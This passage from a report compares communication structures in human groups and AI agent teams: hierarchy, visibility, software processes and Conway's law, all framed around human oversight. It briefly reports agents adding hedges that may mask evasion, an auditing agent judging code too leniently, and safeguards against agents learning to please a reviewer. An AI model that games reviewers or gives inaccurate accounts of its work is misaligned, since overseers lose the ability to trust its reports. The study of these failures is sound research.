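| Errors in 15 trials | 16.6 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Errors never corrected | 6.4 | 6.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

At their best, the wheel groups were faster than the circle groups and used the minimum number of messages. But only the fastest trials showed a clear difference in speed, and times varied so much between groups that Leavitt did not think the experiment had tested speed properly. In theory, five ideal members in a circle could solve the problem in three rounds of messages, the fewest possible for a group of that size. In practice, the circle groups never settled on a procedure, and members mostly kept sending messages until an answer turned up. The wheel groups had usually settled into a routine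 by the fourth or fifth trial.

Leavitt varied only who could write to whom, without appointing leaders or assigning roles, so his experiment is a cleaner test of information channels than most of the later experiments with agents. The channels were enough to produce a leader in the wheel, where 23 of the 25 members said their group had one and all 23 named the person at the centre. Sixteen wheel members could describe their group's network correctly afterwards, compared with almost nobody in the circle. This is some evidence that a central structure is easier to understand, at least for the people inside it.

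The results on errors are less favourable to centralisation. The five wheel groups averaged 9.8 errors, but 34 of their 49 errors came from one group, in which the person at the centre mistook incoming information for answers and passed it on to everyone as the solution. Circle groups made the most errors but corrected 61% of them, compared with 37% in the chain. Circle groups were also less likely than chain groups to end a trial with all five members agreeing on a wrong answer.

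The design of the cards helps to explain how a group could catch a mistake. Each wrong symbol was missing from exactly one card, so only the member holding that card had proof that the answer was wrong. In the circle, that member could tell two neighbours. In the wheel, an outer member could object only to the centre, which had probably sent out the wrong answer.

#### Harder tasks

The advantage of having a central person is less certain on tasks harder than collating symbols. In *Team Network and Performance*, Reagans, Volvovsky and Burt summarize the research as showing that one central person works best for a basic task and a more decentralized network for a complex one. They add that this holds for problems with a defined set of solutions. The best network for ill-defined problems is unknown, because a decentralized team may evaluate ideas well but consider too few, while a centralized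 team may find better ideas but struggle to compare them.

Scholars disagree about which kind of network suits complex and unfamiliar work, according to *Shared language in the team network performance association*. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems* reports an experiment with 1,620 people and seven networks, in which groups solved a murder mystery. The early clues pointed to the wrong suspect, so groups had to change their minds when later clues emerged. More centralized networks did better, possibly because people with few links to one another were slower to adopt the early consensus and so had less to unlearn.

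How a group uses its channels may matter as much as how many it has. Guetzkow and Simon studied a similar task in *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance* (1955). According to the political scientist David Lazer, quoted in Zenpundit's *Speaking of Utilizing “Tribal” Forms*, they argued that groups in which everyone can reach everyone sometimes beat a hub, and that such groups did badly in the earlier experiments because they usually used their channels badly. That fits Leavitt's circle, which never found the quickest possible solution even though its channels allowed it.

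### Authority to send work back

Leavitt varied the communication channels but not authority. Agachan and colleagues, working with AI agents, varied authority and kept the channels mostly the same. They compared two versions of a team that wrote business reports about gaming laptops from product specifications and customer reviews. A Researcher, an Analyst, a Writer and a Critic worked in that order, and a Manager directed the process. In both versions, all the workers read and wrote on one shared board.

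In the hierarchical version, the Manager could reject a worker's output and order a revision, up to twice per report, while in the flat version it could only comment. Each version produced one report on each of 43 laptops, for a total of 86. The researchers drew the models at random from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.5, GLM-5 and Mistral Large 3, and used the same models in the same roles for both reports on a laptop. The experiment therefore tests the effect of authority, because the roles and the workers' information stayed the same. Visibility differed only for the Manager, which reviewed the whole board after every step in the hierarchical version and only the latest output in the flat version.

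A panel of the same five models rated the flat teams' reports more useful, at 4.72 to 4.62 on a five-point scale (p = 0.009). It also rated them clearer, but that result depended on which judges were on the panel. The hierarchical teams used 51.5% more tokens. A program could check the specifications against the product listing, and 85 of the 86 reports had every one right, which left almost no room for improvement.

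The difference arose during revision, since the hierarchical team's first draft was statistically indistinguishable from the flat team's report. When the Manager ordered changes, the Writer typically kept about 88% of the text and added qualifications. The final hierarchical reports had 5.03 hedging words such as "may" and "could" per 1,000 words, against 3.30 in the flat ones, or roughly two more hedges in a report of about 1,040 words. Each revision was also associated with a 0.14-point drop in clarity, but the Manager chose which drafts to send back and may have chosen weaker ones. Without the three runs that hit the revision limit, the drop is about half as large.

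These effects are small, and human raters did not clearly confirm them. Two raters each compared 20 pairs of reports and together preferred the flat one in 21 of the 39 choices that were not ties. One favoured the flat reports by 14 to 6, and the other favoured the hierarchical ones by 12 to 7.

The finding about hedges still matters for oversight because it is the reverse of uncertainty absorption, in which summaries passed up the hierarchy can lose doubts that rest on evidence. Orders passed down can add doubts that may have no basis except the order. An overseer who reads in a final report that a battery fault "may" be due to the charger cannot tell whether the word is there because the reviews were unclear or because the Manager asked for another draft. Agachan and colleagues acknowledge that their word count can't separate honest uncertainty from evasion either.

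### A company of agents

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) judged hierarchy more favourably in *OrgAgent*. Their system is modelled on a company. Three agents in the top layer, titled chief executive, chief technology officer and chief operating officer, plan the work and decide which skills it needs. In the middle layer, a Drafter writes an answer, which a Reviewer and a Specialist may check or refine. The last layer puts the answer into final form and checks its format. In the flat version, the same agents work as peers on a shared record of the discussion for up to three rounds, and the same format check follows.

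The researchers ran both versions on three question-answering benchmarks with three models from 2024 and 2025. MuSiQue requires facts from several paragraphs, MuSR requires reasoning over long stories such as murder mysteries, and SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes some questions that the passage does not answer. Each cell gives the flat score first and the hierarchical score second, out of 100.

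| Benchmark | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 50.3 / 69.0 | 48.4 / 57.6 | 14.6 / 32.6 |
| MuSR | 62.5 / 64.8 | 69.0 / 59.5 | 37.4 / 34.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 28.8 / 63.4 | 31.1 / 63.1 | 28.2 / 44.8 |

The hierarchy won seven of the nine comparisons and used 46% to 79% fewer tokens. Part of its large lead on SQuAD 2.0 comes from declining to answer. Under the default policy, the hierarchical teams abstained on 19% to 37% of the unanswerable questions, compared with at most 3% for the flat teams, though they still answered most of them. A stricter policy that allowed less discussion did about as well on this benchmark with less than half the tokens, so the benefit probably didn't come from long deliberation between the layers.

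OrgAgent changes authority, visibility, role assignment, the number of agents and the number of rounds all at once, so the scores can't show which change mattered. Wang and colleagues describe company-style hierarchy as a way to make teams more interpretable, but they measured scores, tokens, abstentions and the skills that the top layer selected, not whether a person could follow the work. The lower token count is at least indirect evidence of interpretability, since it leaves an overseer less to read. In the laptop experiment, however, the hierarchy made the record longer.

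### Finished work in a fixed order

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) is the widest comparison of structures, with more than 25,000 task runs, eight models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. Four of its protocols differ in who chooses the roles and in what agents know about one another. A pilot compared these four on complex planning tasks and tasks with conflicting interests, using eight copies of GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that is now old. A judge model scored the results from 0.25 to 1.

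| Protocol | Who chooses an agent's role | What the agent knows about the others | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | The agent itself | The finished output of every earlier agent | 0.724 |
| Coordinator | The first agent | What the coordinator's plan tells it | 0.640 |
| Broadcast | The agent itself | What the others intend to do | 0.510 |
| Shared | The agent itself | Which roles agents took in earlier tasks | 0.503 |

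The Shared protocol gave agents almost complete autonomy and scored worst. Despite its name, its agents share only a history of past roles. They all act at the same time and can't see any of the current work, so several may take on the same job. Sequential agents each read everything that earlier agents have produced for the task, then pick a role or sit out.

The Sequential protocol also beat the Coordinator in teams of 16 with stronger models, by 0.875 to 0.767 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by similar margins with DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Dochkina presents this as an argument against hierarchies and fixed roles. But the protocols differ in authority, roles and visibility all at once, and the Sequential agents see the most finished work. Testing whether central control was the problem would require letting the Coordinator's workers see as much of one another's output as the Sequential agents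 do.

The study also provides some evidence for fixed roles. In a separate test with eight agents, Claude did slightly better when the agents chose their own roles (0.594 against 0.574), and GLM-5 did worse (0.519 against 0.574). Dochkina concludes that self-organization suits only strong models. But GLM-5 gained about 12% from the Sequential protocol, so working in order and seeing earlier results may help even a model that chooses roles badly. The tasks were synthetic, and only models judged the results.

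### Why the findings may be compatible

Agachan and colleagues favour less hierarchy, as does Dochkina, while Wang and colleagues favour more, but they mean different things by a flat team. In the laptop experiment's flat team, agents work in a fixed order, and each reads what the earlier ones have put on the board. Apart from its assigned roles, this team is close to Dochkina's Sequential protocol. OrgAgent's flat team is a discussion among seven peers, which is more like Leavitt's circle. OrgAgent's hierarchy also works in a fixed order, moving an answer through planning, drafting, review and a final check.

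On this reading, the better design in each study usually passed finished work forward through a series of steps. The weaker designs reopened drafts based on a manager's opinion, let everyone talk at once, or kept agents from seeing what the others had done. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, and two of the three models did better on MuSR in open discussion, which counts against it.

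Tasks also differ in how easily a reviewer can check the work. An answer on SQuAD 2.0 is a few words long, and the reviewer can compare it with the passage, but a business report has no answer key. Agachan and colleagues suggest that letting a manager send work back helps only when the manager has some way to check it, and does harm when the manager can only offer an opinion. They recommend that managers ask for a revision because of a failed check or a missing section, not a general impression of quality. In the coding team, a group lead would return the refund code if a test failed, but not if it only thought the code could be more elegant. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with 1,000 agents had a way to check the work, since a grader decided whether a proof was finished.

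If the ten coding agents worked in sequence and each could read all earlier output, the team would have 45 one-way channels, half as many as a fully connected team but more than twice the tree's 18. An error by the first agent could reach all nine others, but each agent would read the original text, including its caveats. A false belief in the eighth agent's work could have come only from that agent or the seven before it, so the overseer could read the outputs in order and stop at the first one that contains the belief. The tree has fewer possible senders at each step, but a summary at any step may have left out the reason for the mistake. The sequence is slower, because the tenth agent can't start until the other nine have finished, whereas the tree's six workers can all work at once.

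## Documents, reviews and meetings taken from software development

Designers of agent teams often borrow procedures from software companies, which have long had to split work among people who cannot all follow everything. Each procedure also determines what information one role passes on, who receives it and when.

| Procedure | What it passes on | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements document | What the customer wants | Designers | Before design begins |
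| Design review | Objections to a proposed design | Its author | Before coding begins |
| Test report | Which tests failed, and how | Programmers and managers | After the code has run |
| Stand-up (a short daily meeting) | What each member has finished, will do next and is stuck on | The whole team | Every day |
| Retrospective | What went wrong and which working rules to change | The whole team | At the end of a stretch of work |

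Some of these procedures narrow the flow of information and others widen it. A requirements document gives designers the conclusions of a conversation with the customer but not the conversation itself, so, like a summary, it can absorb uncertainty. In a daily stand-up, by contrast, a payments worker hears a little about orders and search. A design review sends information back to the author, who may or may not have to act on it. When the reviewer is an agent, it may have no way to enforce what it says. In the laptop experiment by Agachan and colleagues, a worker that ignored the Manager's order to revise would have faced no penalty.

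### One feature under three processes

Waterfall runs requirements, design, coding and testing in sequence. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) notes that this can be costly when requirements change or feedback comes late. Later processes were meant to fix this. The V-model pairs each early stage with a test that checks it. Agile divides the work into short cycles called sprints, each of which takes a small part of the product through all the stages.

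Suppose the ten coding agents are building an online shop that must let customers return one item from an order and get a refund in the currency they paid in. In each group, one worker writes code and the other tests it.

Under waterfall, the lead talks to the person in charge and writes the requirements. The group leads read them and write a design for each group. A coding worker reads only its group's design, and a testing worker reads the design and the finished code. The test report goes to the lead. If the payments group lead forgets to include the currency in the design, the coding worker will probably pay refunds in the shop's home currency. The tests will pass, because the testing worker relies on the same design. A person could step in after the requirements, the design or the test report. Comparing the design with the requirements would reveal the mistake before anyone wrote code,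 but a person who read only the test report would see nothing wrong.

Under the V-model, the workers who do the testing get the documents earlier. One of them writes acceptance tests, which check the finished product against the requirements, before the group leads start on the design. Others use the designs to write integration tests, which check that the groups' code works together, and unit tests, which check individual pieces of code. The acceptance test for a customer who paid €20 now fails while the unit tests for the payment code pass, so an overseer can infer that the code probably follows its design and that the design departs from the requirements. The person in charge can also approve the acceptance tests at the start, and a test such as "a customer who paid €20 gets €20 back" is easier to check than a design.

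Under agile, the lead keeps a backlog, a list of everything the product still needs, and picks refunds in the home currency for the first sprint. All ten agents read the sprint's tasks and acceptance criteria, and they learn in stand-ups what the other groups are doing. At the end of the sprint, the person tries out a refund and reads the test report before the lead plans the next sprint, which adds foreign currencies. If those refunds go wrong, the team loses one sprint's work. In the retrospective, the team may adopt a rule that every design must list the requirements it covers. The person can step in more often than under waterfall but has more versions and reports to follow, and a false belief can spread from one group to another in a stand-up.

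### MetaGPT, ChatDev and AgileCoder

The first well-known agent teams of this kind date from 2023. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) turned a software company's standard operating procedures into instructions for five agents. The Product Manager writes a requirements document with user stories and a list of requirements. The Architect uses it to produce a file list, data structures, interface definitions and a diagram of how the parts call one another. The Project Manager assigns tasks, the Engineer writes and runs the code, and a quality assurance agent writes tests. Every document has a fixed format. Hong and colleagues wanted to keep messages from being distorted as they passed between agents, as in the telephone game, and to avoid idle chat.

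All documents go into a shared message pool. Each role subscribes to the types it needs, so the Architect follows the requirements and mostly ignores the tests. A role starts work only when everything it depends on has arrived. Subscriptions reduce how much each agent has to read, but they don't keep anything secret, because any agent can fetch anything from the pool.

In a trial on two tasks, an Engineer working alone scored 1 out of 4 for how well its code ran, and people had to correct the code ten times. With a Product Manager, an Architect and a Project Manager added, the score rose to 4 and the corrections fell to 2.5. The larger team produced more documents, but it also had more agents and used more computing, so the trial can't show how much the documents contributed.

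*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) relies on conversation instead. It divides design, coding and testing into subtasks and gives each to a pair of agents, one that instructs and one that does the work. The pair talks until two revisions in a row leave the code unchanged, or for at most ten rounds. Only the agreed solution passes to the next pair. This kept each agent focused, and it was also useful because the models of the time could not hold the whole history in their context windows. That limit matters less now that context windows are larger. Qian and colleagues add that the chain lets people inspect the intermediate solutions. An overseer who wanted to know why a pair chose a solution would also need the pair's conversation, which the next pair does not see.

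*AgileCoder* (Nguyen, Phan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single pass with sprints. A Product Manager writes the backlog and a Scrum Master checks whether it is feasible. A Developer then writes code, a Senior Developer reviews it and a Tester runs it. At the end of each sprint, the Product Manager compares the test report with the backlog and decides whether to plan another sprint. Each conversation uses only the relevant parts of a shared message pool. The agents use a graph of the dependencies between files to decide what to read when something breaks and what to test again after a change. The programs met an average of 57.5% of their requirements with the graph, compared with about 23% without it.

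Each of the three systems came out ahead on a test that its own developers had put together.

| Test | MetaGPT | ChatDev | AgileCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues: seven tasks, rated from 1 to 4 | 3.75 | 2.25 | not tested |
| Qian and colleagues: share of programs that run | 41% | 88% | not tested |
| Nguyen and colleagues: 14 tasks, share of requirements met | 8% | 33% | 58% |

MetaGPT does better than ChatDev in the first row and clearly worse in the other two, so these results are weak evidence on whether documents work better than conversation. Nguyen and colleagues' tests of their own system, AgileCoder, with one part removed at a time are more informative. On two sets of short programming problems, limiting AgileCoder to a single sprint lowered the score by 1.0 to 2.5 percentage points. Removing code review lowered it by 1.6 to 5.5 points, and removing the tests that agents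 wrote lowered it by 4.5 to 8.3. The test report helped more than the repeated cycle, at least on problems small enough to finish in one sprint.

*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, already lists MetaGPT and ChatDev among the early frameworks. Some companies now hand whole goals to coding agents while people direct and verify the work, according to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026). Documents are still used. *SDAD* (2026) keeps the stages of waterfall, with signed-off documents and explicit conditions for moving to the next stage, and adds agents to every stage. In *A Phased Workflow for Operating LLM-Based Coding Agents*, Kapetanovic, Duricic and colleagues (2026) describe a four-phase workflow at Infobip in which people do most of their checking early. In their experience, mistakes in research and planning grow in later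 phases, and repairing generated code can leave it bloated and fragile. They also say that nobody yet has a good measure of how well such a workflow performs.

### A comparison of waterfall, the V-model and agile

*SOEN-101* (2024) built versions of one agent team using waterfall, test-driven development and Scrum, a common form of agile. In *Evaluating Classical Software Process Models as Coordination Mechanisms for LLM-Based Software Generation* (2025), Ha, Kien and colleagues compared waterfall, the V-model and agile on whole projects. They used the MetaGPT framework to build 11 small programs, including Snake, Tetris, an expense tracker and a QR code generator. They built each program using all three processes with each of four models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, DeepSeek-Chat and DeepSeek-Reasoner), for a total of 132 runs.

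In all three versions, a Developer agent coordinated the others. The waterfall team only passed work forward and had no way to send a fault back. The V-model team had separate agents for unit, integration and acceptance tests. The agile team had a Sprint Manager that kept a snapshot of the code from each sprint. Each sprint ran from requirements to deployment, and Ha and colleagues describe no stand-ups or retrospectives.

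The table gives medians. The last column comes from a one-way analysis of variance, where F is the ratio of the variation between processes to the variation among runs of the same process.

| Measure | Waterfall | V-model | Agile | Effect of process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 13 | 19 | 37 | F = 239.72, p < 0.01 |
| Lines of code | 475 | 934 | 578 | F = 67.16, p < 0.01 |
| Running time (seconds) | 118 | 226 | 450 | F = 7.44, p < 0.01 |
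| Tokens | 13,720 | 29,783 | 30,787 | F = 17.45, p < 0.01 |
| Code smells | 2 | 1 | 4 | not reported |
| Bugs found per test by AI | 18.5% | 8.3% | 35.6% | not reported |
| Manual tests failed | 100% | 90% | 40% | F = 3.27, p = 0.041 |

The processes differed clearly in the time and tokens they used and in the size of the software they produced. Agile took nearly four times as long as waterfall and used about twice as many tokens. Elsewhere in the paper, the median token counts are 16,142 for waterfall, 39,630 for the V-model and 30,408 for agile, which would mean the V-model used the most. The choice of model also affected lines of code, running time and tokens, but not the number of files, and its effect on failed manual tests was not statistically significant (p = 0.073).

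The evidence on quality is much weaker. Agile failed far fewer manual tests, but the p-value of 0.041 would not be significant after a standard correction for running five tests. Agile also had the most code smells, signs of poor structure flagged by an automatic tool. Ha and colleagues count its high rate of bugs found by AI in its favour, but code with more bugs would also produce a high rate. They call agile's advantage in quality "tentative rather than conclusive", although their abstract says agile achieved the highest code quality.

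At least half of the waterfall runs failed every manual test, so the experiment mostly compares programs that did not work. Waterfall in a company lets testers report faults to developers, but this version did not. Agile may therefore have done better because its testers could report faults to developers, or because it used more computing, rather than because it worked in sprints. Nguyen and colleagues' results for the agents' tests also suggest this.

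The comparison has larger gaps as evidence about oversight. The programs were tiny, the models are now old, and there was no baseline run without a process. No one measured how well a person could follow what the agents had done. The number of files and reports suggests that an agile record takes longer to read, but its small steps might be easier to understand.

### Teams with and without a process

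*Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation* (Shafin, Rafi and colleagues, 2025) supplied the missing baseline by comparing a waterfall team of four agents with the same model answering directly. The researchers gave three models 100 tasks, each to write one Python class (a bundle of related functions). They also tested the team with one stage removed at a time. The figures are the share of classes that passed all their tests.

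| Arrangement | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 35% | 46% | 21% |
| Full waterfall | 21% | 32% | 22% |
| No requirements stage | 23% | 29% | 24% |
| No design stage | 21% | 31% | 29% |
| No testing stage | 22% | 19% | 17% |

The full process made the code worse for two of the three models. The exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose direct answers had an unusual weakness. The code used an undefined name in 51 of its 100 direct answers, and waterfall reduced this to three.

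One possible explanation for the losses is that each task already came with examples and a precise description of every function, so the requirements agent was rewriting a good specification. The Architect then read only the rewritten version, and the Developer read only the Architect's design. Details could be lost in each rewrite, and errors such as wrong return values did become more common. But dropping either document helped little, so the loss does not come from any single handoff. Testing was again the most important stage, and removing it lowered DeepSeek's score by 13 points and Claude's by five.

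More recent models may lose less information in a handoff. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026), one agent wrote a design from a list of six constraints, such as a ban on a certain library. A second agent wrote the code, either from the design alone or from the design and the original list. Claude Opus met 94.4% of the constraints in both conditions. A DeepSeek model met 95.8% with the design alone and 98.5% with the list as well. Each condition had only 11 or 12 programs, so the true difference for Opus could be up to about seven points in either direction. The constraints were also short and explicit, which makes them easier to preserve in a design than the reason behind a decision.

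In a larger experiment, Tang had a third agent audit the code and compared its verdicts with those of a rule-based checker. When the two disagreed, the agent was too lenient in 29 cases and too strict in 11. An overseer who relied on an agent's review would have thought the code slightly better than it was.

### Retrospectives and reports in practice

A retrospective is meant to stop a team from repeating its mistakes. Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2026), in *Admitted Is Not Effective*, tested whether agents can hold one. Their agents ran on a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and planned, wrote, reviewed and fixed code for two Python projects. After every ten pull requests (proposed changes to the code), a retrospective agent suggested new working rules for the planning, coding and fixing agents. Another agent, the Notary, accepted or rejected each suggestion and recorded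 the evidence and the reason in a permanent ledger.

The procedure hid the reviewer's instructions from the other agents, and an automatic check rejected any new rule that shared six consecutive words with those instructions. Without these restrictions, the team could have learned to please the reviewer instead of writing better code.

The Notary accepted 55 of 89 suggestions and rejected eight because they cited review comments that did not exist. However, the team did not improve. On 240 runs with new tasks, it solved 62 under the original rules and 56 under the rules it had after ten retrospectives, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

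Gullstrand Heander and colleagues traced the failure to several points in the channel. The reviewer wrote only 0.45 comments per pull request and did not comment on most of the changes that later failed hidden tests, so there was little to learn from in the retrospective. The Notary checked whether a rule had evidence behind it but not whether it worked, and no rule was ever deleted. Agents also followed rules unevenly. They obeyed a planted rule that required one comment per file in 65% of files, but a rule that applied to every function in only 16% of functions. Most of the accepted rules required agents to "verify" something, which leaves no trace in the code, so a person could look up why the team had adopted each rule and still not know whether any agent obeyed it.

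Few of these experiments collected opinions from the people who read the documents. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) includes the opinions of engineers at the company Westermo, where agents wrote reports on why nightly tests had failed. A team of agents took about three times as long as a single agent and cost twice as much, and the engineers did not find its reports consistently better. They found long reasoning, repeated error descriptions and details of the agents' tools unnecessary or confusing, and had trouble interpreting the confidence scores. Plausible but wrong diagnoses could also mislead an investigation. The engineers still valued a report whose diagnosis they rejected if it led them to the relevant log lines.

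## Conway's law and the division of work among agents

A team's communication channels may shape what it builds as well as how it works, a relationship programmers have discussed since the late 1960s as Conway's law. If agents in different groups can't talk to one another, the parts they write may be loosely connected, and an overseer could then check each part separately. The parts may also fail to fit together.

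### Conway's argument

In *How Do Committees Invent?*, published in the magazine Datamation in April 1968, the programmer Melvin Conway argued that organizations that design systems "are constrained to produce designs which are copies" of their own communication structures. Softpanorama's *Conway law* reprints the full text.

In this argument, the system and the organization are both graphs. Each point in the system's graph is a part, and a line joins any two parts that work together. Each point in the organization's graph is a design group, and a line joins any two groups that communicate. Suppose group X designed part x and group Y designed part y. If a line joins x and y, the groups must have communicated to agree on an interface, the rules by which one part calls on the other, so a line also joins X and Y. If no line joins x and y, the groups had nothing to negotiate, so no line joins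 X and Y. Replacing each part with its designers therefore turns the system's graph into the organization's graph, with all the parts designed by one group collapsing into a single point. Mathematicians call such a structure-preserving map a homomorphism.

Conway thought that a manager usually has to divide up the job before anyone has designed the system, and that each division rules out designs that would need a communication channel it doesn't provide. In one of Conway's examples, a research company assigned five people to write a compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run) for the language COBOL and three to write one for ALGOL. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

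This is an anecdote, and the argument has a gap, because two groups can talk every day without connecting their parts. Conway conceded in a footnote that the claim might be trivial, depending on what counts as meaningful negotiation. He later recounted that the Harvard Business Review had rejected the paper because it did not prove its thesis.

A connection between two parts is stronger evidence that the teams building them talked, but only if the parts work together successfully. Softpanorama gives the example of the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost because one team used US customary units and another used metric units for a key operation. The two teams' work was interdependent whether or not they had discussed units.

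### Hiding a module's internals

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) discusses where a designer should draw the boundaries between modules. Its example is a small program that takes lines of text, rotates each line so that every word comes first in turn, and prints all the rotated lines in alphabetical order.

Most programmers would divide this program by processing step, with one module each for reading, rotating, sorting and printing. These modules share tables in memory, so they all depend on how the tables store the text. Parnas proposed giving each module a design decision to hide from the others. For example, one module stores the lines, and the others call it to get a particular character, so they don't depend on how the lines are stored. If a programmer later changes how the program packs characters into memory, only the storage module has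 to change, whereas in the division by steps every module would. Parnas also thought that people could understand his version one module at a time but would have to understand the other as a whole, though he called this a subjective judgment.

Parnas had already proposed something close to visibility rules for human programmers. *Information distribution aspects of design methodology* (2016), a summary of his 1971 paper, explains that good programmers use whatever they know, including facts about other modules that may later change. Designers should therefore control who receives design information, because a programmer "should not possess information that he should not use". In a comment on the summary, Parnas said he would still withhold a module's source code from other teams and give them documentation of its interface instead.

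Informal channels can defeat such a plan. In *Modularization by Information Hiding*, Parnas describes compiler and database experts who exchanged a data format on a napkin over lunch. The format later changed, and their components stopped working because they still relied on the version on the napkin. Two coding agents could exchange information in a similar way by leaving a note in a shared file.

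Hiding the code also doesn't hide its behavior. A developer of the data-storage system Hadoop, commenting on the 2016 summary, described how the database HBase came to rely on a property of Hadoop's file writing that the Java specification did not require. HBase broke when a new encryption feature lacked that property. An agent that can run another group's module could accidentally come to rely on similar properties through trial and error, even if the harness blocks it from reading the code.

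### Evidence from human organizations

*Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2012) compared software from tightly connected organizations, mostly companies, with open-source software that did the same job. The companies' developers worked full-time in small teams, usually in one place. The open-source contributors were volunteers scattered across organizations and countries. If products resemble the organizations that make them, the modules in the volunteers' software should depend less on each other.

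The researchers measured this by a program's propagation cost, the share of its files that a change to an average file could affect. Let M be a table with a 1 wherever one file calls a function in another. The powers M², M³ and so on show which files depend on which others through chains of two, three or more calls. Combining these tables, and counting each file as dependent on itself, gives a table V of all direct and indirect dependencies. The propagation cost is the share of V's cells that are filled. Suppose file A calls B and C, B calls D, C calls E, and E calls F. V then has 15 filled cells out of 36, for a propagation cost of 42%.

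| Type of software | Open-source project | Tightly connected organization |
|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | 7.7% | 47.1% |
| Word processor | 8.3% | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | 23.6% | 54.3% |
| Operating system (Linux and Solaris) | 7.2% | 22.6% |
| Operating system (Linux and XNU) | 7.2% | 24.8% |
| Database | 11.3% | 43.2% |

In every pair, a change to an average file could affect a larger share of the commercial product's files than of the open-source product's, by a factor of between 2.3 and 6.1. For the finance programs, such a change could affect about 36 of 466 files in the open-source product and 222 of 471 in the commercial one, so someone reviewing it in the commercial product would have about six times as many files to consider. Among the volunteer-built open-source products, the spreadsheet had the largest share of files that a change could affect and the fewest contributors,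 19 compared with 60 to 515 for the others.

These figures don't establish that the organization caused the structure. MacCormack and colleagues included only large, successful open-source projects, and a project that volunteers can't work on piece by piece may never become large. If so, modular software could attract scattered contributors rather than result from their being scattered.

In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), Nagappan, Murphy and Basili studied the 3,404 binaries, or compiled files, that made up Microsoft's Windows Vista and contained more than 50 million lines of code. They tried to predict which binaries would fail most after release from eight measures of who had worked on them, including the number of engineers who had edited a binary, how many of them had left the company, and how far down the hierarchy one could find a manager whose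 staff had made at least three-quarters of the edits. Precision is the share of flagged binaries that proved failure-prone, and recall is the share of failure-prone binaries that the model flagged.

| Basis of prediction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational measures | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount and frequency of code changes | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
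| Dependencies between binaries | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of code covered by tests | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The organizational measures predicted failures best, but they include how often engineers edited a binary, which is also part of the model based on code changes. Difficult code may also attract more engineers, in which case their number would be a symptom of the difficulty. Nagappan and colleagues did not test whether the structure of Windows resembled that of Microsoft. Their results concern who edits code, so for an agent team they support restricting which agents may write to a module more than restricting which may read about it.

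The broadest evidence comes from *The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016), a review of 142 studies of whether ties between people match the technical dependencies in their work. Among descriptive studies of firms and industries, 70% strongly supported a match, 22% partly supported it and 8% did not. The pattern isn't limited to software, since the sample also covers cars, aircraft and semiconductors.

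Open collaborative projects were the main exception, with 56% of the descriptive studies finding no match. This is compatible with the low propagation costs of open-source software, because a program can have few dependencies between its files even if the people who work on the dependent files never talk to each other. Contributors to an open project can see the current code and change it without asking its author. *The Mirroring Hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2010), an earlier version of the review, calls this way of coordinating without matching ties "actionable transparency". An agent team with a shared repository may be closer to such a project than to a firm.

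A close match between a firm's organization and its product can also do harm. Colfer and Baldwin describe a trap in which a firm organized around its current product fails to see a better arrangement of the parts. Among makers of photolithography equipment, which is used to produce computer chips, the market leader changed with each new generation of machines because established firms could not adapt to new ways of connecting the components.

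### Choosing the channels to shape the product

If communication shapes design, a manager can choose the product's structure and then set up the organization to produce it. Software engineers call this the inverse Conway maneuver. Conway similarly advised organizing a design effort according to the need for communication.

In an agent team, the harness can keep modules separate by restricting what each agent can read. Suppose a team is building software for a shop, and the lead wants the payment code to be a separate module. The lead writes an interface document that says other parts of the software can request a refund by supplying an order number, an amount and a currency. The orders group can read this document but not the payment code, so it can't build on that code's internal details. An overseer can then test the payment module by sending it sample requests and checking the replies,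 without reading the rest of the software. If the payments group later changes how it stores refunds, the overseer needs to retest only that module, provided the interface and the module's visible behaviour stay the same.

Limiting communication between groups of agents to a written interface would confine some errors to one module and make the product easier to understand, but only if the work is divided in the right places. The product has to be roughly what Simon called "nearly decomposable", with only weak interactions between its parts, and the interface has to cover every assumption that the groups share. If it doesn't specify how to round half a cent, two modules can pass their separate tests and still calculate different amounts for the same refund. Colfer and Baldwin warn that dividing a system too early leaves dependencies like this undiscovered and may cause the whole system to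 fail.

They also report that firms that assemble complex products need to know more than their own tasks require, because they have to coordinate all the suppliers. The lead in the coding team can't open any group's code, so it may know too little to notice that a boundary is wrong. Conway recommended keeping the organization flexible, because the first design is almost never the best. Agent teams are easier to keep flexible, since changing a visibility rule takes far less effort than reorganizing a company.

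### Independent agents writing one class

*The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested whether agents that don't communicate can write code that fits together. In each of 51 tasks, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 wrote alternate methods (functions) of the same Python class, and a program combined their work. Neither agent saw the constructor, the code that sets up the data the methods share. To make disagreements more likely, Chacón Sartori told one agent to store data as lists and the other as dictionaries, which label each entry with a key. For comparison, a single agent with no such instruction wrote the whole class and could see the constructor.

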